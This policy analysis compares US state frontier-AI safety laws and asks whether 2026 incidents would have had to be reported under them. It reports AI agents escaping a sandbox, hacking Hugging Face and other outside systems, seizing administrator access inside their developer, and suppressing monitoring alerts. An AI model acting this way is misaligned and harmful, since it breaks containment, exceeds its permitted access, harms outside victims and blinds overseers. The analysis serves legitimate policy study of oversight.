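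The July version of the bill gave the Attorney General power over the definitions to keep the law current as models changed. He could not have extended the law to poorly funded developers, or to those well behind the frontier, without a new statute. The committee expected dangerous models to need less computing as training became more efficient, so the threshold has to be revisited. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews it every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can act on the department's advice.

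Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 widened the law, but other amendments narrowed the kinds of event that count. The July version of the bill included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among dangerous capabilities. The enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helped human hackers shut down a power grid would probably fall outside that definition, whatever the damage.

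### The first year

Large developers post their frameworks on their own websites and don't file them with the state, so there is no official register from which to count them. Incident reports go to the state but are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, without naming companies. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported.

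The first well-known accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said that models with this rating needed special protections against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous" and said that the report released with the model had clarified it (Fortune, 2026).

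That dispute shows one difficulty with holding companies to rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI both drafted the sentence and explained what it meant, and it gave that explanation alongside the model whose release was in question. A court could reject such a reading, and the ban on misleading statements gives companies some reason to write clearly. But SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a vague promise is easier to defend on that ground than a precise one.

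In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim is easier to check than the first because it depends on whether the assessments were published.

By then the state was investigating a more serious incident from July 2026, in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about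 two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order is a much greater threat than a $1 million penalty, which may be why the state used the older laws.

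OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. It said that since the break-in it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Some of Bonta's allegations still resemble breaches of SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of violating its internal policies and misleading the public about how securely it tested its models. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 whether or not anyone had to report the break-in.

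### Which of the 2026 break-ins were reportable

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

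If the experimental models had passed 10^26 operations, as seems likely, SB 53 covered them. Assuming the break-in at Hugging Face injured no one, OpenAI didn't have to report losing control of its agents, though it certainly had. The break-in would count as a realized catastrophic risk only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The remaining ground for a required report is deception of the developer.

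It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The stolen credentials deceived Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Breaking out of a sandbox does subvert the developer's controls, but exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a "deceptive technique". The exception for tests probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability isn't designed to make a model deceive the people running it. A swarm of agents also attacked an outside company for days before OpenAI noticed, which is decent evidence of increased catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to report, though a less cautious one could have argued in good faith that it didn't have to.

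The same reasoning applies to the other attacks by OpenAI's agents that the complaint describes, on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. The theft of health records can do lasting harm to patients, but that harm is not bodily injury. In another case, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. This case comes closer to meeting the definition because the developer was the target, but the answer still depends on whether the agents deceived anyone.

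The clearest candidate for a reportable incident had no outside victim. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they actually did so in ordinary work rather than in a test, they subverted OpenAI's monitoring, and hiding an alert is a natural example of deception. OpenAI would then have had to report the episode unless it could argue that it didn't show materially increased catastrophic risk.

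The July 2025 wording would have given firmer answers:

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Under the July 2025 wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful | Probably, if it damaged property or cost money |
| Attacks on other outside databases | Doubtful | Probably, on the same condition |
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal systems | Possibly | Probably |
| Agents suppressing monitoring alerts | Probably | Yes |
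| Escape from a sandbox with no damage or deception | No | No |

Under the July version of the bill, developers had to report loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", deception of the developer even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. The September amendments limited some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm", in the committee's words, but the harm that counts is mostly physical, so the harm a company suffers from being hacked generally doesn't qualify.

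The amendment also weakened the 24-hour rule for warning the authorities. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and except in cases of deception, an event now counts as one only after an injury or a catastrophe has occurred.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Few of those cases would have been reportable unless they involved injury or deception. If 80 had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million, at $1 million per violation. OpenAI's potential penalty therefore depends more on how the law defines an incident than on the $1 million cap.

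The state could have learned of some of these events in other ways. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have submitted a report, though the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review reports from the public. Large developers might also have mentioned the escapes in their summaries of risk from internal use, but those summaries cover the developer's assessments, which wouldn't include escapes it hadn't noticed.

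### The case for starting with disclosure, and the case that it is too weak

The working group compared AI with tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it, and AI companies also know more about their products' dangers than outsiders do. Requiring them to disclose what they know lets legislators base later rules on evidence. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, accepts this reasoning. In the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

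The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, defends the law as a "critical first step". It argues that California still needs better ways of evaluating models, a way to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has a stake in the law because he helped lead the working group whose advice SB 53 follows, so the report's concession about incident reports carries more weight.

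Critics see a more basic problem than the reporting rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This prediction was fairly accurate for 2026, when a watchdog group made the main accusations about frameworks and OpenAI learned about its own agents from a company that had been hacked.

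Late amendments weakened SB 53's whistleblower protections by narrowing who qualifies, a change Winshell (2025) criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law does not protect outside testers on contract, who may know a model's dangers better than most employees. It also does not protect engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law.

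Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with a set of principles for AI governance and similarly found that it provides "disclosure of intentions" where the principles call for verified compliance. SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of the principles because it included audits, a regulatory board and a ban on some releases.

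After SB 53's first year, the critics have the stronger argument about verification, but it is less clear that disclosure was the wrong place to start. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because SB 53 had made OpenAI's promises binding. The gap in incident reporting exists because the law requires too little disclosure, and the legislature could largely close it by restoring the July 2025 wording. The state would then learn of more escapes, but it still wouldn't know whether a developer was following its framework before one happened.

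Some of the law's opponents and doubters have since moved closer to the critics' position. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for others to compete. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In September, he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

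The recommendations that followed in November would change the basic design of SB 53. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. It would also require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals would need legislation to replace the current duties. AB 1, introduced in December, would amend SB 53 directly.

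## New York's RAISE Act: from a ban on risky releases to a disclosure law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as SB 1047 would have done in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to replace its text with text close to that of SB 53. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Descriptions from before December 2025 usually refer to the much stricter first version.

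### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classified a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The duties fell on "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A developer would have priced the computing at average cloud rates and counted only the final training run, so failed experiments would not have added to the total.

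Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention.

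Suppose a developer's tests find that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that users can get past its refusals in an afternoon. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to fix the safeguards or withhold the model. It also could not have used the model internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. Under a disclosure law, the developer can release the model if its own framework allows the release and it describes the test results truthfully.

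This ban was closer to a negligence rule than to strict liability, although *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by the policy analyst Justine Gluck, classifies it as "strict liability". Under this ban in the June bill, a developer could have been penalized only for taking an unreasonable risk, whether or not anyone was hurt. Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, by seeking a court order or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

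AI Alliance (2025), an association that represents open-source developers, wrote to legislative leaders two days before the bill passed. According to its summary of the letter, its main complaint was that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models by making developers liable for uses they can't control. The bill did limit that liability by counting harm caused by someone else only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions give real protection to developers of most open-weight models. They help less if a model is dangerous without its safeguards, because people predictably remove safeguards and the only sure way to prevent that is not to publish the weights.

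### The distillation clause

The June bill had a second definition of a frontier model, which no other state AI safety law has copied. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that floor works out as follows:

$5 million ÷ $2 = 2.5 million chip-hours

2.5 million × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

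That is about one twenty-eighth of 10^26. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens of a frontier model's output would take 4.2 × 10^24 operations and cost about $5.8 million, so it would have counted as a frontier model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would not have counted, because it would cost only about $130,000. The New York State Assembly's first draft, from March 2025, set no minimum cost in the definition, so every model a large developer distilled from a frontier model would have counted.

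The clause would mostly have covered the smaller models of companies that already had a large one. A company that had trained a frontier model from scratch would have passed the $100 million spending threshold for large developers with that model alone. A startup that distilled one model for $5.8 million would have had a frontier model but no duties, because it would have had to train eighteen such models to pass the threshold.

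The distillation clause mattered because developers often release their models in several sizes. A company might keep its most capable model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and block some requests, and publish the weights of a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model may keep much of the dangerous knowledge, but the company can no longer monitor how people use it. The clause would have required the developer to test the smaller model and barred its release if the risk was unreasonable. Without the clause, the law does not cover a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even when it covers the model it learned from.

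The distillation clause would have been difficult to apply. It covered supervised training on a larger model's output that gave the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities", but it didn't define "similar". Most distilled models are somewhat weaker than the original, and a developer could have argued that such a model fell outside the definition. The clause also set no minimum share of the training data that had to come from the larger model. Many developers now mix AI-generated text into their data, and it was unclear whether a model counted as distilled if such text made up only 5% of its training data.

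### Why the governor rewrote it

In New York, a governor can make signing a bill conditional on legislators promising to amend it straight away, a practice known as chapter amendments. In December, Governor Hochul used it to propose replacing the bill's entire text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had explicitly wanted a stronger law than California's (Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025)).

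Hochul gave two reasons. In her signing memorandum, she said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also wanted New York and California to have "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind (GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*).

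The first reason fits the removal of the release ban, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. It doesn't explain why she wanted to cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, since the lower figure is no more specific. Nor does it explain why the distillation clause, which had a definite dollar floor, was removed rather than better defined. The wish to match California explains both changes.

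It was also what much of the industry wanted. Two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, had lobbied unsuccessfully against the bill in the legislature, and by November tech groups were pressing Hochul to reject it (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025)). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like this one. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned over the bill for three months, attacked one of its sponsors and donated to Hochul's re-election, according to San Francisco Public Press. Some universities joined the campaign against the bill, although it exempted their academic research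 (*New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*). But more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged.

It is hard to tell how much the lobbying influenced the outcome. The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that Tech:NYC wanted the act to be closer to California's law. But according to sources cited in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, her proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the association preferred some of the bill's wording to SB 53's. If Hochul had only been following the association's requests, she would presumably have kept that wording. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

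### What the amended law requires

The sponsors won back a few provisions in the final negotiations. City & State (2025) described the outcome as a rewrite based on California's law "with just a handful of changes to strengthen it". The full text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article.

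| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Other frontier developers | No category | Basic duties, as in California |
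| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Universities | Exempt for academic research | Exempt for academic research on AI, if in New York |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The maximum penalty for three violations would have been $70 million under the June bill. It is $7 million under the amended law and $3 million under SB 53. The amended penalties section also drops the earlier mention of court orders, though the law leaves the state's powers under other statutes intact.

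New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but its deadline now applies to far fewer events. The June bill covered a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of technical controls, and the theft or escape of model weights. These events counted if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The amended law uses SB 53's definition, which mostly requires an injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer.

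In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents acted on their own and got past technical controls. Under the June wording, OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning of it, provided the models were developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Under the amended wording, the duty to report would be as doubtful as it is in California. The law was not yet in force when the attack happened.

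### Spending and revenue compared

The June bill covered developers based on how much they had spent on computing, while the amended law uses their whole corporate group's revenue in the previous calendar year. The change does not affect whether an established company such as Google is covered. It matters most for a young, independent laboratory with rich investors and few customers.

A laboratory that spends $400 million training one frontier model and has $20 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the June bill. It would have had to write a safety protocol and obey the release ban. Under the amended law, it is an ordinary frontier developer, which has the same basic duties as in California but doesn't have to write a safety framework. The state also can't fine it for breaching those duties, because the New York State Senate's text provides penalties only for large frontier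 developers.

The laboratory may remain in the lighter tier after its model becomes popular. If it releases the model in February 2027 and earns $700 million that year, the full duties begin in January 2028. For eleven months, the public could be using one of the most powerful models in the world before the developer has to publish a plan for its risks. A spending test avoids this delay because the developer spends the money before the model is finished.

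The revenue test does have advantages. Companies already keep accounts of their revenue, whereas each developer would have estimated its own computing costs. The test also addresses Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that SB 1047 would hold a well-funded startup to the same rules as a giant company.

Removing the $100 million cost condition also widened the law, because the amended law will still cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations if computing becomes cheap enough to train them for less than that. At late-2026 H100 rental prices, however, such a model still costs well over $100 million, so nearly every developer of one would have had the full duties under the June bill. For now, the swap mainly moves low-revenue developers into the lighter tier.

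A smaller change affects companies that buy a model. Under the June bill, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the developer's duties. The amended law defines a frontier developer as whoever trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that buys a model without buying its developer may have no duties for it.

### A regulator with room to add rules

Unlike California's SB 53, New York's law has a dedicated regulator. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT, disclose their main owners and pay a share of its costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that register, an official record that California lacks.

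In September 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman, a technology compliance lawyer, as DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration had opened by mid-November, when Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

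DIGIT can also write regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could ask developers for more information after an incident, and perhaps about escapes that injure no one. It probably can't use regulations to bar a release or bring distilled models back under the law, since the legislature removed both provisions from the statute. In its yearly reports, due from January 2028, DIGIT can recommend changes for the legislature to make.

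## Outside inspection: Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1

New York's regulator will be able to ask developers for more documents, but the developers will still write them. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an outsider to check their compliance. California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced five months later, would put state-assigned evaluators inside the companies. Both build on the disclosure duties in SB 53.

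### The yearly audit in Illinois

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers the same developers as California's law. Each large frontier developer must retain an independent third party once a year to audit its compliance. The act has detailed rules on the auditor's competence and on screening for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

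Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* uses the term "compliance audit", which is more accurate because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release. The auditor can ask for the test records and report that two releases went out without the test. But if the framework allows a release even when the model does alarmingly well on the test, the developer can release that model and still comply. Illinois, like California, lets developers decide what their frameworks promise.

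The act's whistleblower rules and some disclosures to the state begin on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. A developer that becomes large after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes large in January 2029 and the audit duty begins around April 1. Companies that are already large take on the framework and audit duties on the same day, so an auditor who arrives early in 2028 will have only a few weeks of compliance under Illinois law to examine.

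Illinois copied much of the rest from New York. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must pay fees and file a statement of who owns them. Only the state Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An auditor who visits once a year depends heavily on what the company chooses to show, so employees are an important second source. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee who reported a problem every month, and send officers and directors a summary of reports every quarter. Covered employees may also report directly to the state through the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's amended law has no whistleblower provisions, according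 to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. OpenAI has backed matching state laws under the name "reverse federalism". If large states copy one another's rules, companies get something close to a national law without waiting for Congress and avoid most of the patchwork that OpenAI complained about in 2024. Matching can also keep a state from going further, as when New York's governor cut the RAISE Act down to California's text, though Illinois still added audits.

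### How California came back to inspection

California's legislature had removed a plan for audits from SB 53 in 2025. A year later Newsom asked his own administration to reconsider the idea. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The Government Operations Agency had until November 16 to advise on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

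- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, to carry out periodic audits
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents

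The verifiers would be organizations that the state certifies under SB 813, which Newsom signed earlier that month. The agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the certification criteria. Newsom also sped up AB 1405, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes as a mandatory registry for AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits.

The agency's report came out on November 18. Its outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and legal design, and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The report went beyond the order's four questions by proposing that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's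 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

According to the Governor of California's summary of the report, the new baseline standards would bind all AI companies, but the bill that followed applies only to frontier developers.

### AB 1: evaluators inside the company

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, the first day of the new legislative session. Its sponsors are California Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as a co-author. Support from the Speaker and the Attorney General gives the bill a much stronger start than most.

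The bill would lower the compute threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25. On the H100 chips of the earlier examples, renting at $2.74 an hour, the new threshold works out as follows:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million × $2.74 = about $19 million

Many companies could afford to train a $19 million model but not to spend the $190 million needed for 10^26 operations. Most of those companies would have only the lighter duties. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the strongest requirements apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that trains one $19 million model a year and spends $50 million on researchers would fall below that threshold.

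AB 1 uses spending where SB 53 uses revenue, which brings in two kinds of company. A laboratory that spends $400 million on a frontier model while earning $20 million would have full duties under AB 1 but only basic ones in New York and Illinois. A company with $3 billion in revenue whose biggest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under SB 53. AB 1 would make it a frontier developer, and probably a large one, since that training run alone costs about $150 million at the same rental price.

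Spending on "frontier AI R&D" is harder for an outsider to check than revenue. A company could record some of its training costs as product engineering. The difficulty would depend largely on how the state defines the term and whether it can see the company's accounts.

Frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Recursive self-improvement would count as a catastrophic risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the developers would not get to choose them.

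AB 1 also addresses the gap in incident reporting that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that the public knows about the recent escapes largely because companies chose to disclose them. Her bill would extend reporting to that kind of loss of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, or one hour instead of 24 if lives were at imminent risk.

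The California Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown capability, while AB 1 would let the state decide when to use one. Such an order could stop OpenAI or Anthropic from running a model on its own servers, but it could not recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

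| Subject | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Who inspects | An independent auditor the developer hires | Evaluators the state assigns |
| When they inspect | Once a year, from 2028 | While working inside the company |
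| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | 24 hours, or one if there is imminent danger |
| Emergency halt | None | Orders to suspend training, use or release |

Even if AB 1 passes quickly, evaluators may not arrive soon. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster start needs a two-thirds vote or some other special route. On the usual schedule, AB 1 would take effect in January 2028, the same month the Illinois audits begin. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty.

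Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit the pace of development itself. Frontier developers would report every month how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share of computing for reducing risk. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker argued race dynamics are eclipsing safety checks. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

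### What inspectors could catch

The main argument for inspection is that developers have reasons to describe their own conduct favorably. Moses contends that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important facts, such as models going rogue. Competition makes this worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker and Bonta, said that developers know of basic safety practices but largely don't follow them because nobody is willing to risk falling behind. If he is right, the public can learn little from a published framework until someone checks whether the developer follows it.

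A yearly auditor would almost certainly have missed the 2026 attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. But an auditor with access to OpenAI's incident logs could have found many of the 80 or more cases in which the company lost control of its agents during testing, and asked what the company did after each one. That might have led to better containment before July.

An evaluator inside OpenAI would have had a better chance of raising the alarm in time, but might still have missed the attack. OpenAI's own staff were on site with full access, and they learned of the attack from the victim. Besides being on site, the evaluator would have needed separate monitoring, or at least the time and skill to read the company's logs without relying on its summaries. AB 1's 24-hour deadline would not have helped before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report.

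### The objections

Qualified auditors are scarce. The audit clause withdrawn from SB 53 would have taken effect in 2030 to give the profession time to grow, but Illinois's requirement starts two years earlier. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, so governments will be competing for the same people. AI laboratories also want to hire them and can usually pay more.

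Auditors' work will also grow. Analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The number of audits will rise more slowly, because Illinois requires one for each large developer rather than one for each model, but an auditor will have much more to check at a developer with ten models than at a developer with one.

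Auditors' dependence on the companies they audit is a harder problem, and Illinois is more exposed to it than California would be. An Illinois developer picks and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron and approved its misleading accounts until the company collapsed in 2001. Conflict-of-interest rules can forbid such consulting contracts, but the developer still pays the audit fee.

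AB 1 avoids this by letting the state assign the evaluators. After months of working among a company's staff, the evaluators could still adopt the company's view. American bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, and when David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision in 2009, he found its examiners too deferential. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would leave just as they had learned how a laboratory works.

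Outside inspection also creates a security risk. A serious evaluator needs access to unreleased models, details of their safeguards, and perhaps test results that show how to make something dangerous. Each extra person with that access is another target for spies or thieves. Embedded evaluators have an advantage here, because working on the company's premises and equipment is safer than sending the material to an auditor's office. The outsiders would be few compared with the thousands of employees a large developer already has to trust, so the risk seems to be a reason for strict vetting more than for having no inspectors.

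Cost matters little for the companies involved but raises a problem with Illinois's penalties. Suppose a thorough audit takes ten specialists a full year, at $400,000 each:

10 × $400,000 = $4 million

A $4 million audit would cost 0.8% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer large. It would also cost more than the maximum fine, which is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If the state treated a missed audit as a single violation, a company could save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine. However, few well-known companies would want the publicity, and the Attorney General might find several violations in one missed year. A company could also hire two specialists for a few weeks, and whether that met the audit requirement would depend on how strictly the state applied the rules on competence and access.

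Mowshowitz argues that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 fall on the frontier laboratories and would put them at a disadvantage, whereas some critics will say that costs like these protect the big laboratories from smaller rivals. His argument is mostly right for AB 1 because of its $100 million spending test. A few OpenAI employees, including Jason Wolfe, have welcomed both bills, though they don't speak for the company.

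The objections concern how a state should inspect, and the case for some inspection is strong after 2026. State-assigned evaluators suit the problem better than auditors hired by developers, but using them requires far more people with rare skills. Illinois's audit is easier to start with. Its worst weakness, inherited from SB 53, is that if a company's framework is undemanding, an honest audit will find that the company did everything it promised.

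### Could Washington displace these laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money. Moses says the task force is targeting California's laws, among others, and expects any binding safety requirement to meet the same resistance.

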